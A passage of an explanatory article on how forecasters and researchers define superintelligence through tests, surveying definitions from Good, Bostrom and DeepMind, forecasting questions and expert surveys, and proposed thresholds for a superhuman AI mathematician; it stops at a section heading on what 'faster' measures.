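# Defining superintelligence by a benchmark: theorem proving, programming and the problems with such thresholds

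## What is superintelligence, and why do forecasters want a test for it?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually every cognitive field. The idea often comes up in debates about how far artificial intelligence (AI) will advance and how soon. Anyone who predicts a date for superintelligence has to say what evidence would convince them that it had arrived. Some forecasters have settled on mathematics and programming, where other people could check the evidence that a machine had outdone the best professionals.

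The British statistician I. J. Good gave an early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected such a machine to design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Because his definition covers "all" intellectual activities, Good did not have to argue separately that the machine could do engineering research. A machine that only proves theorems is not guaranteed to have that ability.

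In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He meant this to cover social ability and wisdom as well as creative work in science. He left open what such an intellect would run on and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and are far worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he described an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *AI as IA* (2025), a chapter on AI and human enhancement, quotes the 2014 definition and notes that Bostrom also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences,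 which vastly surpass people in one area and are no use outside it.

These definitions are broadly similar, but their differences matter when someone has to decide whether a system qualifies. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a reference page on AI alignment theory, defines superintelligence most strictly, as outperforming every human on every cognitive problem. No system could meet this definition if it were taken literally, because a careful child can already play noughts and crosses perfectly and so can't be outperformed. The page therefore allows elsewhere for performance that is optimal but no better than a human's.

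Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a higher standard in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. To count as a superintelligence, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and it must take perhaps a tenth of the time. These hypothetical experts can use only the technology of 2010. Without such a limit, the experts would improve as their tools did, and in the extreme case they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem.

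### Speed, numbers and quality

In his book, Bostrom distinguishes three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or group across many very general domains. Today's companies and research fields still fall short of that. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones.

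A machine can have one of these advantages without the others. A competent but unremarkable mathematician's mind, run at a thousand times normal speed, would prove routine lemmas faster than any living person but might never have the kind of idea a famous theorem requires. A million copies of the same mathematician at ordinary speed could split a proof into a million cases and finish within hours, but they would take about as long as one person on an argument in which each step depends on the one before. A third machine might think no faster than a human and need ten years for a proof that no human would ever have found.

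*Superintelligence 5* gives the more everyday example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching at once are only slightly faster than one.

Bostrom thought the difference between the three forms would eventually stop mattering. They have different "direct reach", meaning that they are good at different tasks to begin with, but each could create the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. He may well be right, but this does not help much with forecasting a date, since AI could pass a test of speed and a test of quality years apart.

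### Why a forecast needs an observable event

Besides defining an ultraintelligent machine, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Even with a loose definition, it was easy to see that he was wrong, because no machine in 2000 came anywhere near his description. Bostrom's 1998 paper made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, which ends around 2033. That forecast will be harder to judge, because a loose definition fails as systems get close to meeting it, and Genewein and colleagues already describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

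Forecasters also need a score to tell who forecasts well. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the standard tools as rules that measure the gap between a probability judgement and what happened. The best known is the Brier score. In its simplest form it is (p − y)², where p is the forecaster's probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so someone who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. If nobody can agree on whether the event happened, the forecast cannot be scored, and the score cannot be used to tell careful forecasters from careless ones.

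Forecasters who define superintelligence differently can seem to disagree about the future when they don't. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at 70% and another puts it at 20%. If the first means a machine that beats every mathematician and the second means one that beats everyone at everything, they could hold identical views about what will be built.

There is some evidence that this happens with the neighbouring term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI at about the human level. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychological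 test batteries, ranked levels of capability or the efficiency of learning new skills. Definitions based on replacing human labour could not be applied without economic data. As he says, he chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, so the exercise is a demonstration and not a validated result. Still, he seems right that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort.

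### From a concept to a test

Operationalisation means replacing a vague concept with something people can observe and judge. The driving test is an example. The public wants to know whether a new driver is safe, but nobody can see safety directly, so the authorities substitute a drive of about half an hour with an examiner. They write down in advance what counts as a serious fault and who decides. These rules correspond to forecasters' resolution criteria, the written rules that settle whether, and when, an event has happened, and the pass mark corresponds to the threshold.

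The closest thing in AI to the examiner's route is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the system's answer exactly matches the correct one.

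Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. A driving test has it if those who pass are safer on the road than those who fail. But a learner who has memorised the local test route can pass without being safe, even if the examiner applies the rules correctly.

Mathematics benchmarks can also test too narrow a range of problems. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions reused from AIME, an American competition that students sit without calculators. The setters chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a language model will handle larger numbers.

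Bean and colleagues, with 29 expert reviewers, examined 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. About 32% compared results with a human baseline (the measured performance of people on the same tasks), and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The human baseline matters most here because a benchmark without one can rank AI systems against each other but gives no direct evidence that any of them is superhuman.

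### Rigour against relevance

Karger and colleagues think better drafting can't fix the whole problem. Writing about existential risks, or threats to the survival of humanity, they describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Some questions have answers that anyone can verify but may not bear on what matters, while others plainly matter but can't be settled for decades, if ever.

Definitions of superintelligence involve the same trade-off between relevance and ease of testing. The standard that Genewein and colleagues propose is about as relevant as a standard could be, but applying it would require tens of thousands of experts to work for ten years with 2010 technology, and no one is going to arrange that. Checking whether a system scores above some figure on a published set of problems takes only an afternoon, but the result may be very weak evidence of superintelligence.

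Karger and colleagues recommend a mix of exact questions whose relevance is doubtful and important questions that are hard to resolve, rather than a search for one perfect question. For the hard-to-resolve questions they propose Reciprocal Scoring, in which organisers split skilled forecasters into teams and each team predicts the other's median judgement. Forecasters get feedback within days, even on a question about 2070. The three researchers acknowledge that the method measures agreement among good forecasters, which is a weaker standard than truth.

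They also offer a way to put a number on relevance. Take an early event A and a later outcome X that people care about, and ask forecasters for the probability of X if A happens and if it does not. The Evidence Ratio is

|mean P(X given A) − mean P(X given not-A)| ÷ (ε + average spread of forecasts within the two branches),

where the spread is a standard deviation and ε is a constant in the denominator. A high ratio means that A would move forecasts of X a long way, and that forecasters roughly agree on where it would move them.

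In their example, A is a score above 70% by 2030 on APPS, a set of programming problems, and X is annual world economic growth above 15% by 2045. The invented forecasts for X are 45% if AI reaches that score and 10% if it does not. If the forecasts in each branch had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the ratio would be about 3.5, ignoring ε. For comparison, they replace A with the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series. The forecast for X is then 15% whether or not the team wins, so the ratio is zero.

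The illustration also operationalises the branch labelled "AI is strong at software engineering" as a score on one dataset. Whether the score measures that strength is a question of construct validity, which the Evidence Ratio cannot settle because it is calculated from forecasters' own beliefs about what such a score would mean. If they all overrate the benchmark, the ratio will be misleadingly high.

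### Why mathematics attracts people who want a test

Mathematics seems to reduce the trade-off. It is hard enough that very able people have failed for generations to solve some of its open problems. It is also prestigious, and many people treat skill at it as a sign of general intelligence, so a machine that outdid the best mathematicians would impress even those who distrust benchmarks. Its results are also unusually easy to check. A proof that may take years to find can be confirmed in a tiny fraction of that time. Researchers call a field a verifiable domain if an automatic procedure can check answers quickly and with little computation. Some programming qualifies too, since a computer can run the code against tests, although tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

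The strongest kind of checking uses a formal proof, which is written in a language so strict that a computer can verify every step. Lean is one such language and includes the software that does the verifying. To prove on paper that two even numbers add up to an even number, a mathematician writes the numbers as 2m and 2n and notes that their sum is 2(m + n). In Lean, the author first states the claim in the formal language, including what "even" means, and then supplies a proof in which each step follows by a fixed rule of logic from axioms, definitions or results that Lean has already checked. Software tools can fill in many of the small steps, but a small core program called the kernel checks the finished proof and rejects it if it has any gap. Readers therefore don't have to trust the author, which is useful because AI can produce more proofs than people want to read. Genewein and colleagues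 mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them formalised in Lean, but readers still have to find the errors in the others themselves.

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches what the author meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and someone who forgets this can correctly prove the wrong claim. The checker also cannot determine whether a theorem was worth proving.

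So a mathematical threshold can be unusually rigorous, but its relevance remains open. Whether an AI system has passed a given threshold is a separate question from what passing it would show. With the driving test, the examiner's sheet is enough to establish that someone passed, but finding out whether passing predicts safe driving takes years of accident records.

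## How have forecasters written the threshold down?

Probably the most literal attempt to put a date on superintelligence is on Metaculus, a website where users earn points for accurate forecasts. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, the user casens (2021) asked how much time would pass between a modest form of AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The rules define a superintelligent AI as one that can do any task humans could do in 2021, at least as well as the best humans in that field. The examples include professional e-sports, physical sports, cooking, psychotherapy, discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, original art, and the design of software and AI. The AI may do these things itself or design specialised agents to do them, so each agent needs only the skills for its own task.

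An AI that lacks a skill still qualifies if it could learn or invent it in less than seven days, using the internet and about as much computing power and other resources as other AIs of its time have.

This definition is extremely broad, but it only requires an AI to match the best humans, whereas Bostrom's requires it to greatly exceed them. The AI must match them in every field at once, which no person has come close to doing. The definition also includes sport and cooking, which fall outside the intellectual fields that Good and Bostrom had in mind. An AI that settled every famous open problem in mathematics would fail if it couldn't produce a good enough football team within a week, even though the cause might be slow manufacturing rather than a limit of the AI.

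The seven-day limit applies to acquiring a skill, not to using it. A scientist capable of Nobel-level work may need ten years to produce any, so it isn't obvious what an observer could check at the end of the week. The rules leave the date to "widespread media and historical consensus", which is a loose way to apply a fairly exact definition.

On 26 October 2026, the median forecast on casens's Metaculus question was 28.1 months from weak AGI to superintelligence, based on 357 forecasters. The middle half of their combined forecast ran from 8.45 to 117 months. The median had been 42.2 months in November 2024 and 32.6 months in late October 2025.

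Barnett's older Metaculus question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), asks about a "superintelligent oracle" instead. An oracle usually means an AI system that answers questions and does not act in the world, so football and cooking should not count. In late 2024 the median forecast for the oracle was 19.7 months, less than half the wait that forecasters then gave for a superintelligent AI. A year later it was 21.2 months, and the gap between the two questions had shrunk to about 11 months. Forecasters seem to think that a good part of the wait for a superintelligent AI is for abilities other than answering questions well, although different people answered the two questions.

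### Tests, judges, votes and checklists

The 28 months start from a milestone that Metaculus defines by a list of tests. To settle Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a single system has to pass four of them:

- a Turing test, in which judges hold text conversations and try to tell the machine from a person, of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize;
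- at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only makes sense to a reader who understands the situation;
- a score at the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam, working from images of the pages;
- learning to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

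The system must also be able to explain its reasoning, so that four specialised programs joined together would not qualify. These requirements are all deliberately easy for a typical college-educated person to meet.

Somebody has to run the tests, and their detailed rules can exclude a system for reasons unrelated to its ability, even though tests look like the most objective way to decide. The SAT rule allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. The training data of a language model trained on much of the public web very likely includes more than ten, and outsiders usually cannot count them. In the late October 2026 figures, the median date for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, but a quarter of the probability lay before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of that probability may come from people who never updated their forecasts, and some from people who think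 a system that could pass already exists.

Metaculus also has a harder version, about the first "general AI system". As Alexander summarises it in *Through a Glass Darkly*, the system must answer expert-level questions on any subject, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. It must again pass a Turing test and be able to explain its choices. The median forecast for this version was 8 November 2030.

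Adding 28.1 months to September 2027 is a mistaken way to work out when Metaculus expects superintelligence, because both forecasts have long tails towards late dates, and adding the medians of two such forecasts usually gives too early a result. The sum is January 2030, ten months before the general AI date, even though an AI that can do everything could also assemble Lego. The forecasts also drew on different numbers of people. About 1,900 had answered the general AI question, against 357 for the months to superintelligence.

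Some forecasters doubt that any such list captures generality. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small prediction market, gave a 76% chance that the first system to pass the harder version would not deserve the name AGI. The market's creator would decide, based on whether they felt comfortable calling the system AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a named judge on a larger scale in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-range questions). Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that, for one question, participants estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters' medians were 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, and the experts' were 3%, 45.5% and 85%.

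A judge can consider all the evidence, including whether developers trained a system to pass one particular exam. But a forecast about Bostrom's verdict combines a prediction about AI with a guess at his standards. Two people who agree about the technology could still give different forecasts because one of them thinks he is hard to impress. A question that runs to 2100 also needs a rule for how to resolve it if the judge dies first.

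In the same tournament, forecasters also estimated when AI would pass a list of tests somewhat harder than those for weakly general AI. The superforecasters' median date was 2060. Over several months of discussion, the spread of their estimates shrank by about 40% on both this question and the one about Bostrom's verdict. Among the AI experts, the spread grew by 35% for the list of tests and by 207% for Bostrom's verdict. Only nine experts answered the first question and five the second, so this is weak evidence, but the wider spread on Bostrom's verdict is what one would expect if the experts discovered during the discussion that they had different ideas of what would satisfy him.

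One user of Manifold, a prediction market site, objected to letting a single person choose the criteria and proposed a vote. Each month the site's users vote on whether weak AGI exists and, from September 2024, on whether weak superintelligence does. The polls don't define either term, except to say that a "weak" system need not be able to manipulate the physical world. Traders bet on whether yes answers will outnumber no answers on superintelligence within six months of first doing so on AGI. When the market opened, about a third of respondents thought weak AGI already existed.

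The market's rules cover the case in which voters declare superintelligence before AGI. That order is impossible on any ordinary meaning of the words, but a poll could produce it because the people who vote may change from month to month. A vote measures when people start using a word, which could happen because machines improve or because people apply the word more loosely. Users who have bet on the market can presumably vote as well.

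Even when given the same definition, researchers disagree about how close superintelligence is. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and defined superintelligence as considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Of those who answered, 5.9% said it already existed, while 12.7% thought it could take more than 25 years. The sample is small, but the respondents all publish on AI.

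*Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, a checklist by the consultant Alan Thompson (2024), defines AGI as performance at the level of the median human and superintelligence as performance at the level of an expert in practically any field. That is a much lower bar than the others set, since an ordinary expert is well below the best human. Yet the 50 indicators go far beyond it. They include a major new mathematical proof and the resolution of a major conjecture, but also the end of crime, a ban on human drivers and travel faster than light. As far as physicists know, nothing can travel faster than light, and a ban on human drivers depends on legislators at least as much as on AI.

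Thompson marks each item as not achieved, partially achieved or achieved, mostly from announcements. In November 2026 he credited AI agents with progress towards a new discovery, after they found what looked like an unrecorded Maya site in Mexico. He withdrew the entry after learning that archaeologists had mapped the site in a 2025 paper, which the agents had missed. To his credit, he published the correction, but the episode suggests that marks based on recent news are provisional.

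### Every task or every job

The longest series of expert forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which since 2016 has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The surveys mostly ask about a milestone called high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

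Other respondents get a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. A further question, closer to superintelligence, is how likely machines are to be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. In the survey, "vastly better" means vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so a machine that only matched people at a tiny fraction of the cost would count.

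| Definition | Breadth of tasks | Human reference | Margin | Speed and cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, superintelligent AI | Any task humans could do in 2021, including physical ones | Best in each field | None, a tie is enough | Under seven days to acquire a missing skill | Media and historical consensus |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests | Typical college-educated person | Fixed pass marks | Under 100 hours of play for the Atari game | Test results |
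| Metaculus, general AI | A longer list, including Lego assembly | Expert, for knowledge questions | Fixed pass marks | No cost limit | Test results |
| Tournament, Bostrom affirms AGI | Up to the judge | Up to the judge | Up to the judge | Up to the judge | Nick Bostrom |
| Manifold polls | Undefined, but need not be physical | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Majority of voters each month |
| Thompson | Practically any field | Expert | None | No limit | Thompson |
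| AI Impacts, HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Better | Must be cheaper | Nobody, respondents only give dates |
| AI Impacts, full automation | Every occupation | Human workers | Better | Must be cheaper | Nobody, respondents only give dates |
| AI Impacts, vastly better | All professions | Humans | Vast | Vastly cheaper is enough | Nobody, respondents only give probabilities |

In every survey, respondents have predicted that full automation of labour will come decades after HLMI, although the two are nearly the same. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, and if anything sooner, because it requires only that the machines could be built.

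| Survey taken in | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2016 dates come from Alexander, and the next two rows follow *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 survey. The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on that survey, gives the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059 rather than 2060.

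The forecast date for HLMI moved by 19 years between the first survey and the last, a period in which AI went from beating people at Go to writing essays and working software. Within the 2024 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 56 years.

According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and ways of asking may contribute. The idea that a job is more than a collection of tasks doesn't seem to explain it. A surgeon, for example, takes responsibility for a patient over months, but "every task" surely includes that, and it is hard to see how it could account for half a century.

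The order of the questions may matter more. Before respondents to the occupation questions give a date for full automation, they estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated and estimate a date for it. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone asked only about machines and tasks in the abstract. If so, the occupation answers may be more carefully considered, although they could be too late if people overrate the difficulty of the job they picked.

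Alexander has a simpler explanation. He thinks many respondents had never considered the matter in these terms and made up an answer on the spot, so small changes of wording had large effects. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants got the HLMI question and others got the question about full automation, so they would have had no chance to notice the conflict.

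He found a similar problem in a question about sorting images into classes. The 2016 respondents asked for the year with a 50% chance of success said 2020, while those asked for the chance of success by 2026 said 50%. Both answers can be right only if there is no chance of success first coming between 2020 and 2026.

Even the superforecasters in Hadshar's tournament gave inconsistent forecasts. In a survey afterwards, they gave a 3.8% chance that "transformative AI" would arrive by 2070. The survey defined this as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. They gave only a 3% chance of such growth by 2100 when asked about it in the same survey without the label. The AI experts gave 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. Any such growth by 2070 would also count as growth by 2100, so the probability for 2100 cannot be lower.

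An abbreviation can also hide a change of definition. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013, also uses HLMI, but for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is far easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than anyone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attaches this easier definition to the AI Impacts results when it describes the 69-year gap. The gap would look much more reasonable under that definition, since most professions are easier to automate than all of them.

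Even when the wording is fixed, a survey's median depends on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives a few pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a continuous curve to each person's pairs and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. In the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the raw answers had a median of 100 years until an even chance of full automation, which would mean 2116. The usual headline figure for that survey is 2138.

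Survey results also depend on who responds. For its 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied. AI Impacts suspects that the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it uses to compile its list.

### Dates for mathematics

AI Impacts also asks about milestones narrower than HLMI, two of them in mathematics. One is to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in today's top mathematics journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". The other is to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates whose problems have known solutions. Both are easier to picture than HLMI, but neither requires the machine to be faster than the best mathematicians.

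A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose to, build a system for it within a year. A task can therefore become feasible before any such system exists. This makes the date hard to check, because someone would have to establish what a laboratory could have done.

According to Alexander, the median forecasts in the 2016 survey were 2066 for the theorems and 2051 for the Putnam. In the 2022 survey they were 2037 and 2027, which is 29 and 24 years earlier. These were the largest shifts toward an earlier date among the 32 milestones Alexander compared, while the typical milestone moved three years later.

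The 2016 theorem date is also odd because it is later than the HLMI date from the same survey. The median forecast was 2066 for publishable mathematics but 2061 for HLMI, which requires machines to do every task better than people, including proving theorems.

VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 22 years, or about 2045. That forecast seems to have moved later, from 2037, even though most others moved earlier that year. Part of the difference may come from how each source calculated its median. The same respondents gave 27 years for solving a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

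Experts' dates deserve some caution even for milestones this concrete. Alexander recruited judges to decide which of the 32 milestones AI had reached, and they credited ChatGPT with five. Respondents to the 2022 survey had expected those five to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed.

One clear advantage of narrow milestones is that disagreements about them are more likely to be real. The 2026 review of AGI forecasting describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. That gap of 51 percentage points probably reflects different expectations of AI, because the problems have exact statements and mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a solution. By contrast, the 56-year gap between HLMI and full automation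 may reflect little more than which question each person was asked.

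## What would "proves theorems faster than the best mathematicians" have to specify?

The phrase "proves theorems faster than the best mathematicians" is less definite than "solves a Millennium Prize problem" because it leaves open which theorems count, which mathematicians the system has to beat and what "faster" means. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Terence Tao states his hypotheses about future AI more precisely, in terms of the task, the field, the tools, the cost, the amount of human supervision and the criterion for success.

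### Three published definitions

Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave the shortest definition at a conference in September 2025. According to *The path to a superhuman AI mathematician* (Mols, 2025), he asked the audience to imagine the set of all possible theorems, of which humans have proved only some. He said a superhuman AI mathematician is one that can "prove more theorems than humans have". The abstract for his talk, *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?*, disputes the belief that human-made training data limits what AI can do. A rough definition is good enough for that purpose, since any theorem AI proves that humans have not is evidence against such a limit.

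Jacob Hilton, who works on theoretical AI alignment, set a far more demanding standard in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. Given a problem, the AI must return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, provided that a human mathematician could have found an informal one in about ten years. Doing ten years' work in two hours is a speed-up of more than 40,000 times in elapsed time, or 10,000 times if the mathematician works 2,000 hours a year.

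The most detailed version is Manifold's *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?*, a market by the user dreev. The AI must solve any problem that fits on one page if a team of Fields medallists could solve it. The page may cite peer-reviewed papers as background. The AI must also beat the best humans on every metric, including cost and speed, but it need not be good at choosing which questions to ask.

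| | Arora | Hilton | dreev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which theorems | Any | Any that a human could settle in about ten years | Any that fit on a page and that the human team could solve |
| Which humans | Everyone so far | One mathematician | A team of Fields medallists |
| Time | No limit | A couple of hours | Less than the best humans need |
| Cost | No limit | No limit | Less than the best humans charge |
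| Success rate | Irrelevant | Every time | Every time, apart from trick questions |
| Who accepts the result | A proof checker | A proof checker | dreev, with outside help if needed |

### Why counting theorems fails

A very short program would satisfy the literal wording of Arora's definition. The program starts with a list of the axioms of a formal system, applies every rule of inference to everything on the list, adds the results and repeats. Everything it adds is a theorem with a valid proof. An even simpler program could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 1 = 3, that 3 + 1 = 4 and so on. An ordinary computer could prove billions of these uninteresting theorems in a day, surely more than mathematicians have ever published.

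Arora presumably meant theorems that a mathematician would bother to prove. The definition could capture this by requiring the AI to prove everything that humans have proved, and something more. But without a time limit, the listing program passes this test too. If its axioms are strong enough for ordinary mathematics, every theorem that people have proved from them will eventually appear on its list, though the wait would be absurdly long. A search through every possible text of 1,000 symbols, in an alphabet of 50, has to cover about 10^1,699 texts, and the proof of a serious theorem is much longer than 1,000 symbols. The program has no way of telling which of its theorems are worth proving, and a plain count of theorems doesn't require one.

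The problem also arises with systems much cleverer than the listing program if they set their own questions, because they can always raise their theorem count by setting easy ones. Harris (2025) reports in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?* that Arora expects AI to generate questions as well as answer them.

The count therefore needs to weight theorems by importance, and it is hard to think of a mechanical way to do this that works. Weighting by the length of the shortest proof would give almost no credit for 2 + 1 = 3, but it would give a lot to a theorem that gives the trillionth digit of π, which takes an enormous calculation to prove and is of very little interest. The number of later papers that use a theorem would be a better guide, although those papers can take decades to appear, and AI systems that write papers could inflate the number by citing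 one another.

That leaves human judgement. Forecasters have brought it in by several routes:

- Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* relies on Wikipedia's list of conjectures as it stood on 1 August 2025. Nobody can pad a frozen list, but the easiest entry on it counts as much as the hardest.
- Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks, sorts a set of unsolved problems into four grades. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* gives the names of the top two as "Major Advance" and "Breakthrough". These sound like grades of importance, but Manifold's *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on the hardest math problems* describes them as levels of difficulty, which is a different thing, as the digit of π shows.
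- Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, made a bet with the mathematician Daniel Litt that uses the standard of a journal. In Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, the AI must produce number theory papers as good as those in *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field. Litt decides whether they are.

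A journal's standard is probably the closest of these to what mathematicians mean by importance, but even it can mislead. One trader on dreev's market imagined an AI that writes 300 *Annals* papers by finding counterexamples to conjectures. The papers would all be publishable, but they would all show the same skill. The AI would be the greatest mathematician of all time by some measures, but he thought it would be stupid to settle the question on that basis.

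Whoever weights the theorems should do so before the test. If the AI's developers can choose the theorems afterwards, they will choose the ones it proved.

### Which humans, and with what tools?

The threshold would have to specify that "the best mathematicians" means the best in each problem's field, because the world's leading geometer may be worse at number theory than hundreds of number theorists. Comparing the AI with a team of Fields medallists has the same weakness if none of them works in the right field.

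Teams and individuals are also good at different things. Tao gives an example in *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a 2026 keynote at Stanford. Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 70 million of each other, but he had not tried to get the smallest possible number. An open online collaboration called Polymath 8 brought it down to 246 in about a year. Tao thinks such projects excelled at breadth but were less good at producing the deep insight that comes from one person working alone for years. An AI could therefore improve on Zhang's number more than any individual could, yet less than a large collaboration. It could also outdo the collaboration at that task without being able to come up with Zhang's original idea.

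Even a careful author can switch between comparing AI with the best mathematicians and comparing it with ordinary ones. Litt (2025), in *AI outperforms humans in all mathematical research areas by 2028?*, asks whether AI tools will have an absolute advantage over human mathematicians in every area of research, but he will resolve the question as yes if the tools outperform most professional mathematicians, "e.g. me". Most professionals never publish in *Annals*, so AI could outperform them years before it outperforms the best.

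The criterion must also specify what help each side gets. In Manifold's *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems*, the humans may work together and use papers, textbooks and computers, but not AI for mathematical reasoning. The AI may run code and proof assistants, but it gets no mathematical ideas from people beyond the statement of the task. Banning AI for the humans keeps the standard fixed, much like the 2010 technology limit that Genewein and colleagues set for their experts.

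Hilton's definition is hard to apply here because it depends on what a human could have done in ten years. If the AI fails to solve an open problem, the failure counts only if a human would have solved it in that time, which nobody knows. Testers could use solved problems instead, but the AI may have read the solutions during training.

The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed an experiment that avoids the second difficulty. *From Solvers to Research* describes his "AlphaZero Test", in which a theorem prover has to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. The answer is known because Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s, but he built on decades of other people's theory. The machine would have to work without that theory, which makes the test much harder than Deligne's task.

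OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a recording of a public conversation with Tao, includes a fairer version of the test. Developers could train a model only on what people knew by a certain date, then give it problems that people solved later. The human solvers' names and publication dates would be on record, and there might also be some record of how long they took.

### What does "faster" measure?

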